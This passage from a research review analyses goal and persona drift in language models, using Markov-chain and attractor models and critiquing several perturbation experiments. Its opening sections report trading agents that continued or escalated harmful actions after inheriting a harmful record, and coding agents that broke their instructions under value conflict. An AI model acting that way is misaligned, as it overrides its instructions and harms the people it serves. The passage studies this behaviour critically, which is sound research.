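Word-for-word copying cannot explain this, because the option to continue describes a new action. Renaming and reordering the options made little difference. The models also did not simply match the most common kind of action. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview always chose a harmful option when only one of the three earlier actions was harmful. GPT-5.5 did so at most 3% of the time after one harmful action, but 76% after two.

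Rodríguez Salgado reports that the models often escalated, which would suggest that they had adopted an objective and were pursuing it further. The average harm scores suggest that escalation was less common. Continuing scored 7 and escalating scored 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview always chose one of the two and averaged 7.60, so it escalated in 20% of scenarios. The same calculation, with the two safe choices included, gives about 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so both models mostly stayed on the existing course.

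The added sentence also makes this different from ordinary goal drift, because a model that obeys it is following an instruction and has to infer what strategy the record shows. Without the sentence, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still chose a harmful option in 76% of scenarios. But Rodríguez Salgado did not test a safe record with the neutral prompt, so it is unclear whether the harmful record caused those choices.

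In coding agents, drift seems to depend more on the direction of the pressure than on the length of the record. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that agents increasingly broke their instructions when the pressure favored a safety-related value, such as security over convenience, while the number of steps had a much less consistent effect. If agents were mainly copying their own past violations, longer records should have increased drift more reliably. GPT-5 mini drifted most towards safety-related values here, although it had resisted well in most of the trading tests. A model's resistance therefore seems to depend partly on which values are in conflict.

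### A simulated life that narrows

Agents with no task can also get stuck repeating themselves. *AutoPersonas* (Li, 2026) describes "self-locking" in the simulated life whose repetition barely changed with temperature. The system writes new events from a summary of the person's situation, then uses those events to update the summary. If the old summary has too much influence, each new event fits it and appears to confirm it. In a simulation of three years, the person kept returning to the same places and gathering information for decisions they never made. This looks more like repeating an action than pursuing a goal.

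The main measurement of self-locking is weak. Eight models each wrote 40 days of life with five events a day, and every model passed 90% repetition by day 11. An event counted as repeated if its category had ever appeared before the current five-day window, and each model's events fell into ten or eleven categories. If each event were picked at random from ten equally likely categories, the 25 events from the first five days would include any given category with probability $1-0.9^{25}=93\%$. Random events would therefore also pass 90% repetition on day 10.

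A finer, more informative count shows that the models introduced 11 to 17 new themes in the first ten days but only 2 to 8 in the last ten. Some decline is normal, since common themes appear early. But a modified version of the system still introduced 19 new themes in its last ten days, so the decline need not be this steep.

The paper cites two causes, the models' preference for likely events and the influence of stored summaries and memories, but does not isolate either. It states that the eight-model test cannot separate the models' tendencies from the effects of the particular character or prompt. In the full system, the modification reduced theme repetition from 61.8% to 39.4%, but each condition was run only once, and the company keeps the design secret.

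Another comparison might have isolated the effect of feedback, because its baseline supposedly ran without feedback from the rest of the system. But the baseline's published figures are identical to GPT's in the eight-model test, where earlier events did feed into later ones, so the same run may have been used for both. The baseline also repeated themes more (88%) than the full system did before the modification (61.8%), although the full system reused more summaries and memories. The two setups differ in other ways, but if stored summaries were the main cause of repetition, one would expect the full system to repeat themes more.

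### From voice to goals

Evidence about voice and theme applies only partly to goals. Conversations between copies of a model narrow without outside pressure, whereas the newer trading agents barely drifted until they inherited a bad record. Self-reinforcement could explain both results, since it can protect a goal as well as undermine it. A conversation has no correct course, so a slight bias can grow. An agent that starts out following its instruction fills its context with examples of doing so, and copying them helps it keep following the instruction. Arike and colleagues make a similar point about agents that resist steady pressure but fail when they have to change direction.

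An agent's description of itself is also a poor guide to its goals. In tests by Menon and colleagues, several models named the right objective but still failed to act on it. A persona measure based on the models' statements would have missed this drift.

No published experiment cleanly separates copying from inference in goal drift. One could give agents one of two records of equal length, one in which an agent buys the same solar company every quarter and one in which it buys a different low-emission company each time. If agents copy particular actions, the first record should have the stronger effect. If they infer an objective, the second should, because varied purchases leave fewer other explanations. The experiment could also have the solar company buy a coal plant, to test whether agents who had read the first record favored the company or low emissions.

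Even then, attention heads that copy concepts could carry "low emissions" across varied purchases without the model inferring anything about the buyer. To test this, researchers could keep the purchases fixed and change only the stated reason for them, for example by saying that a broken ordering system had placed them all. The drift should then weaken if it comes from inference, but stay mostly unchanged if it comes from copying.

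## What follows from treating the context as a state

The tests proposed so far for personas and goals all change part of the context and then observe how the model continues. They can work because the weights and the sampler stay fixed, so the context alone determines the probabilities of what comes next. In dynamical systems terms, the context is the state. Taking this literally gives "attractor" a definite meaning for language models and leads to falsifiable predictions.

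### A chain that never returns

Let $s$ be the context and $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ the probabilities of the next token, after the sampler has applied its temperature and any truncation. One step of generation is

$$y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s),\qquad s'=(s,y)$$

The sampler draws $y$, and appending $y$ to the old context gives the new context $s'$. This process is a Markov chain because the next state depends only on the present one. For text this is a weak restriction, since the present state contains the whole conversation.

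In some systems, the state includes more than the visible text. Kong and colleagues gave their model instances a searchable memory, so the state includes the contents of that memory. A trading agent's state includes its portfolio, so an agent that has recovered its goal can still look as though it has drifted.

An unbounded context only grows, so the chain never returns to an earlier state. As Farid also concludes, any attractor in generated text must therefore be defined on a summary of the context, such as the most recent tokens or a score for wistfulness.

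A summary like this can omit information that affects how a conversation continues. Suppose the latest message in two conversations is the same wistful farewell, but one follows thirty wistful messages and the other follows an hour of debugging. A measure based on the last message would treat the two as identical, though they would probably continue differently. Researchers should therefore check whether earlier text improves predictions made from the summary before they call a region of summaries an attractor.

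### What a finite window changes

Real models can read only a limited number of tokens. If the software drops the oldest token whenever a new one arrives, the number of possible contexts is finite, though enormous. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that the resulting Markov chain visits each state at most once while the window is filling up. Once the window is full, the chain can eventually get from any full window to any other, because pure sampling gives every token some chance. It therefore has exactly one long-run distribution, which does not depend on the prompt.

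Taken at face value, this would mean that every conversation with a given model has the same destination. But the guarantee says almost nothing about conversations of realistic length. For a window of $K$ tokens, Zekri and colleagues bound the remaining influence of the prompt after $n$ tokens by

$$(1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K\rfloor-1}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in $K$ steps. A model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has $V^K$ full windows, so $\varepsilon$ can be at most $1/V^K$. For GPT-3, with about 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048, that is about $10^{-9628}$. The bound stays close to 1 until the model has written about $10^{9631}$ tokens. The real chain may forget its prompt much sooner, but the theorem does not show that it does.

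The researchers also trained a tiny model on a sequence of 0s and 1s, with a context window of three digits. The model took about 300 steps to reach its long-run distribution at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it still hadn't reached that distribution after a million steps.

A chain can have one long-run distribution and still seem to have two attractors. Suppose a conversation is either wistful or plain. With each message, a wistful conversation turns plain with probability 1 in 1,000, and a plain one turns wistful with probability 1 in 4,000. In the long run, the conversation is wistful 20% of the time. Yet a conversation that starts wistful has a 97% chance of being wistful after 30 messages, and the influence of the starting state takes about 550 messages to halve. Physicists call such long-lasting but impermanent states metastable. If personas are attractors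 at all, they are probably metastable.

With truncation, a model may no longer have a single long-run distribution. A conversation can't leave a locked repetition loop, so if a model has two such loops and both stay locked once the window is full, a conversation that enters one can never reach the other. Where it ends up then depends on the prompt or on chance.

### Four predictions that could fail

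None of this helps to decide between feedback, inference and training, because each of them explains why $\pi$ has the values it has. Any model with fixed weights can be described as a Markov chain. Calling a persona an attractor is a stronger claim, because it implies that a settled conversation returns to that persona after a small disturbance. If there are several attractors, it also implies that the starting point affects which one the conversation reaches, that a large enough disturbance moves it to another, and that recovery is slower after a disturbance almost large enough to move it.

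To see how the last two are connected, let $x$ measure a conversation's tone, with 1 for wistful and $-1$ for matter-of-fact, and suppose that each message changes it by the rule

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+0.2\,(x_t-x_t^3)$$

The tone is stable at 1 and at $-1$. It can also stay at 0, but any slight push from there grows, so 0 is the threshold between the two basins. The table shows what happens when a disturbance moves a wistful conversation to a new tone.

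| Tone after the disturbance | Messages until the tone is back above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 29 |
| −0.01 | Never; the tone settles at −1 |

Slow recovery is a useful prediction because the simplest kind of feedback does not produce it. In the linear model described earlier, with feedback strength $a$ below 1, a disturbance of any size shrinks by the same factor with each message, and there is no threshold.

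Hardly anyone has tested for slow recovery. *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling* (Guo, 2026) treats generated text as a chain of interacting particles and finds that a measure of correlated fluctuations peaks sharply near one temperature. In physics such peaks often accompany slow recovery, but recovery has to be measured separately. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for thresholds, in which competition between possible outputs inside a single attention head can make text go from good to bad partway through. Neither result concerns a persona returning after a disturbance.

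### Thirty-step loops and their twins

The most direct test of return so far is by Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*. A program repeatedly fed the output of gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, back to it for 30 steps at temperature 0.8. The experiments separate the model from the rule that builds the next context. If $X_t$ is the context and $Y_t$ the new output, the three rules are:

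| Rule | Next context | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Append | $X_t$ followed by $Y_t$ | Continue the text |
| Replace | $Y_t$ alone | Paraphrase, or summarize and negate |
| Dialog | $X_t$ followed by $Y_t$ with a speaker label | A curious user talks to a helpful agent |

In the standard setup, the program kept only the last 12,000 characters. Halfway through a run, at step 15, it inserted a perturbation, usually text from late in a run that had started from a different prompt. To locate a run at each step, Kaplanski embedded the last 4,000 characters and sorted the embeddings into 12 clusters.

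The experiment also included undisturbed twins, pairs of runs with the same prompt and no perturbation. In the append loop, 35% of twins ended in different clusters. A study without such a control could easily mistake this ordinary divergence for an effect of the perturbation. (The figure comes from 600 pairs, but each pair counts twice, once in each order, so its margin of error is wider than the published one.)

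The twins ended in the same cluster 65% of the time, so the prompt has some influence on the outcome but does not fix it. In longer append loops of 40 steps, the position at step 10 predicted the final cluster with 80% accuracy, which fell to 73% when the test prompts came from a different family, such as creative writing instead of practical advice. For dialog, the same change reduced accuracy from 60% to 34%, so much of the apparent predictability there came from recognizing the kind of prompt.

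The next table gives results for append loops with the standard memory limit, from 200 runs at each perturbation size. The last column counts runs that jumped to a new cluster at the insertion and ended in that cluster.

| Tokens inserted | Ended in a different cluster from the undisturbed twin | Excess over two undisturbed twins | Jumped and stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 7 points | 4% |
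| 50 | 51% | 16 points | 7% |
| 120 | 63% | 28 points | 9% |
| 200 | 62% | 27 points | 13% |
| 400 | 67% | 32 points | 16% |

With about 40 inserted tokens, half the runs ended somewhere different from their twins, but subtracting the 35% leaves only 15 percentage points. Of the 200 runs that received 400 tokens, 69 jumped to another cluster at the insertion, and only 32 of these were still there at the end. Another 24 had moved on to a third cluster, and only 13 had returned to their old one.

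The content of the inserted text also mattered. In an earlier, smaller experiment, an off-topic paragraph had no more effect on append loops at 400 tokens than at 20, and both rates were below 35%. Dialog loops often ended in a different cluster after as few as five off-topic tokens, and larger insertions did not make this more common. Kaplanski interprets this as a sign that dialog loops are fragile. Because the effect did not grow with the size of the insertion, it could also be ordinary divergence between dialogs, which may well exceed the 35% measured for append loops.

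### Does memory explain which changes last?

Kaplanski then repeated the append experiment with larger perturbations and the full history in the context. A run "ended elsewhere" if it jumped at the insertion and finished outside its old cluster.

| Tokens inserted | Jumped | Jumped and stayed | Ended elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 18% | 31% |
| 400 | 68% | 29% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 41% | 69% |
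| 1,500 | 94% | 51% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 32% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 41% | 78% |

With limited memory, the share of conversations that ended elsewhere reached only about 36%, at 400 tokens. With the full history, it levelled off at 75% to 80% from 1,500 tokens on. Kaplanski attributes the difference to the memory limit, which eventually removes the perturbation from the context, so the conversation can drift back.

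The published numbers do not support this explanation very well. The two headline figures come from different doses, and the limited-memory loop never received more than 400 tokens. At that dose, 34.5% of the limited-memory runs jumped at the insertion, compared with 68% of the full-history runs. Memory can hardly explain this difference, because the program had not yet deleted anything: the context was only about 10,000 characters long, and 400 tokens add about 1,600. The two experiments may have drawn their cluster boundaries differently. Among runs that jumped, the share that ended elsewhere was almost the same, at 56 of 69 (81%) with limited memory and 78% with the full history. Those 56 runs are only 28% of the total, and the stated 36% is higher than the share that jumped.

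The timing is also a problem, because the model wrote roughly 9,000 more characters after the insertion, so a 400-token perturbation would still have been inside the 12,000-character limit at the end of the run. By then the program would have deleted mostly text from before the insertion. If that text kept the conversation from changing, limited memory should have made lasting change more common. Testing both kinds of memory at every dose, with one shared set of clusters, would settle the question.

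The largest insertions, at 1,500 tokens, are about 6,000 characters long and fill the whole 4,000-character stretch that the embedding covers, so a jump is nearly automatic. Some undisturbed runs must also leave their step-15 cluster by the end, and the 75% to 80% figure is not corrected for this. The smooth rise with dose is compatible with a sharp threshold in each run, because averaging runs with different thresholds would also produce a smooth curve. Inserting the same text into many copies of one settled conversation would show whether that conversation has a threshold.

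Still, the changes seem to last. Kaplanski continued the runs with 1,500 tokens or more for another 50 steps, and the share of runs in the cluster they had first jumped to did not fall. For the 2,000-token runs, it rose from 31% to 46%, which removed most of the dip in the table.

### Repeated and varied perturbations

Large perturbations normally combined excerpts from several runs. As a control, Kaplanski filled the same length with copies of a single excerpt, about six for 1,500 tokens and twelve for 3,000. After the repeated excerpt, 54% to 58% of runs ended elsewhere, compared with 74% to 79% after varied excerpts.

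The share of conversations that jumped and stayed was about the same after twelve copies of one passage as after twelve different passages. If copies pulled the conversation towards themselves, that share should have been higher after the copies. There were more departures after varied text, but the additional ones went to other clusters. Kaplanski suggests that repetition gives the model a clearer signal to recover from.

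Inference could also explain part of this, because a model can learn more about a possible writer from six different excerpts than from six copies of one. But different excerpts also suggest different continuations, which would make the runs vary more even if the model inferred nothing about character. The repeated condition had only 50 runs per dose, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The result is therefore modest evidence against verbatim copying as the main cause of these loops, and it does not identify another cause.

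### When the rule does the work

After a perturbation, 94% to 100% of replace loops ended in a different cluster. This result alone doesn't show that the loops are easily disturbed, because the latest text in a replace loop is the entire next context, so the inserted text had become the new state. Kaplanski therefore tried showing the model the perturbation for one step, then removing it and keeping the model's response.

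| Loop | Perturbation stays, 80 / 200 tokens | Visible for one step, 80 / 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Append | 54% / 70% | 40% / 36% |
| Replace, paraphrase | 92% / 98% | 32% / 18% |
| Replace, summarize and negate | 90% / 92% | 18% / 12% |

In the append loop, a single exposure had little effect on where runs ended, leaving the rate close to the 35% for undisturbed twins. The three loops use the same weights but respond very differently, so stability is a property of the whole system of model, task and memory. Each time an agent's software replaces its history with a summary, the agent resembles a replace loop, and the summary becomes its new starting point.

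Kaplanski calls a loop "attractor-like" if it meets three of four criteria: predictable endpoints, recurrence, robustness to the choice of embedding, and some form of contraction or re-entry. The append loop and both replace loops qualify, though only narrowly under a stricter version of the criteria. The dialog loop, the closest to a conversation between personas, fails the stricter version. None of the criteria requires a loop to return after an outside disturbance, which is the most important test for the stricter sense of "attractor".

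The work has one author and covers two models from one company, gpt-4o-mini and, in a replication, gpt-4.1-nano. The clusters reflect both topic and style, so a run that moves to a different cluster may have changed only its topic.

### Cutting the feedback

In a different kind of experiment, Irrgang removed feedback altogether. Small models that write one character at a time in two languages generated text either normally or without the characters they produced ever entering their context. The weights, random seeds and probabilities at each step were the same in both versions.

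With feedback, the text drifted from its opening and switched between regimes, roughly the habits of the two languages. In a model trained on both languages together, the text switched three times in a typical run, and its fidelity to the opening fell from 79% to 54%. Without feedback, fidelity was 93% and a typical run had no switches.

Part of this result follows from the definition of the chain. If new characters never enter the context, the state never changes, so nothing can build up. The experiments with partial feedback are more informative. Any amount of feedback above zero produced the drift, and so did feedback that arrived up to 100 steps late. It mattered little which characters were returned, as long as they varied. Self-reinforcement should depend on the model reading its own words, so this drift seems to depend more on a changing context than on copying.

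The effect is also the opposite of persona convergence, because the text wandered with feedback but not without it. Small character-level models are very different from chat assistants, but the result shows that feedback doesn't always narrow what a model writes.

Irrgang also found that clustering the model's internal states did not reveal which regime the text was in, although a simple classifier trained to identify the regime was right 96% of the time. Cluster-based measures like those in the 30-step loops could also miss real changes of state.

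### One assertion, repeated without end

Feedback could also be weaker than it appears if its effect has a limit. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues proved that when a prompt contains one question and the same asserted answer $N$ times, the model's internal state at every layer and its scores for the next token approach finite limits as $N$ grows. These limits depend on the question, so enough repetition makes the model adopt the asserted answer for some questions but never for others.

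This happens because an attention head takes a weighted average over the context. Suppose the other text has a total weight of 100 and each copy of the assertion has a weight of 1. Ten copies then receive 9% of the attention, 100 copies 50% and 1,000 copies 91%. The average approaches the content of the copies but cannot go beyond it. The proof makes this precise for models with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order, and extends the argument through the layers.

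In tests on six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, most layers had stopped changing by 1,000 repetitions, except in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where fewer than half had stopped on one set of questions.

The loop experiments left open whether the barrier around a repetition loop keeps growing. A loop is a prompt followed by many copies of one text, so the theorem implies that the scores at each position in the loop level off. Under pure sampling with an unlimited context, every such loop must therefore end eventually, though this may take impractically long.

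The result applies less directly to personas because the model in these tests never read its own output. Repeating an identical assertion also adds very little information, so a sensible reasoner would stop updating after a few repetitions. The ceiling therefore fits both copying and inference, but it does count against the idea that accumulation alone can push a model to any extreme. If a persona keeps intensifying over a long conversation, the new messages must be adding something that the earlier ones lacked.

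### Is it only a new vocabulary?

A skeptic could accept all of this and still object that describing conversations in terms of attractors explains nothing. Saying that a conversation is in a wistful basin only means that the model gives wistful messages a high probability in that context. Everything about basins and barriers follows from the one-step probabilities, so the new terms only redescribe those probabilities.

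An experiment in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) supports the objection. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered each of 61 prompts 20 times, and 27 of the prompts produced both correct and false answers. Akarlar then copied internal activations from one answer into another at a single step. Copying activations from a false answer into a correct one spoiled it in up to 87.5% of 24 trials, while the reverse repaired a false answer in at most 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that false answers form a deep basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

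But without any intervention, the model answered these prompts correctly only about 10% of the time. If a disturbance just made the model choose its answer again, most correct answers would be lost and most false ones would stay false. The controls with unrelated activations covered only attempts to correct false answers, so they cannot rule out this explanation for the correct answers that became false. Calling the false answers a "deep basin" may therefore mean only that the model was likely to give them anyway.

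The objection can be answered because persistence and thresholds are measurable, and average likelihoods do not determine them. For example, two models could both write wistful messages 90% of the time but differ in persistence. The first chooses the tone of each message independently. The second is wistful with probability 0.99 after a wistful message and 0.09 after a plain one.

| | Independent choice | Persistent tone |
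|---|---|---|
| Share of wistful messages | 90% | 90% |
| Average length of a wistful stretch | 10 messages | 100 messages |
| Average wait for a wistful message after a forced plain one | 1.1 messages | 11 messages |

Forcing a single message would reveal a difference between the models that counting wistful messages would miss. A skeptic can fairly answer that this is still a fact about likelihoods, since the second model's probabilities depend on the previous message. Calling the context a state therefore adds no new cause. Its value depends on whether a few measured quantities can predict what happens under conditions other than those in which they were measured. The escape law for repetition loops does this, since one gap in scores predicts escape at many temperatures, but nobody has shown the same for a persona.

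Kelly, in *Compression Dynamics Control*, defends the vocabulary along these lines and proposes a measurement. For a regime $\gamma$ of a model $M$, the asymmetry coefficient is

$$A(M,\gamma)=\frac{R_{\text{out}}(\gamma)}{R_{\text{in}}(\gamma)}$$

which compares resistance to change in the two directions, out of the regime and into it. Kelly concedes that existing evidence supports only the preconditions for such dynamics and does not establish them. As the experiment on false answers shows, the coefficient would also need a correction for how common each regime is to begin with.

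For personas, researchers could first measure how long a conversation's tone takes to recover from chance shifts when nothing disturbs it. They could use those times to predict how the tone will recover from an inserted message of a given strength, then insert the message and compare the result with the prediction. An accurate prediction would justify calling the persona an attractor, but the recovery could still come from copied words, an inferred character or trained habits.
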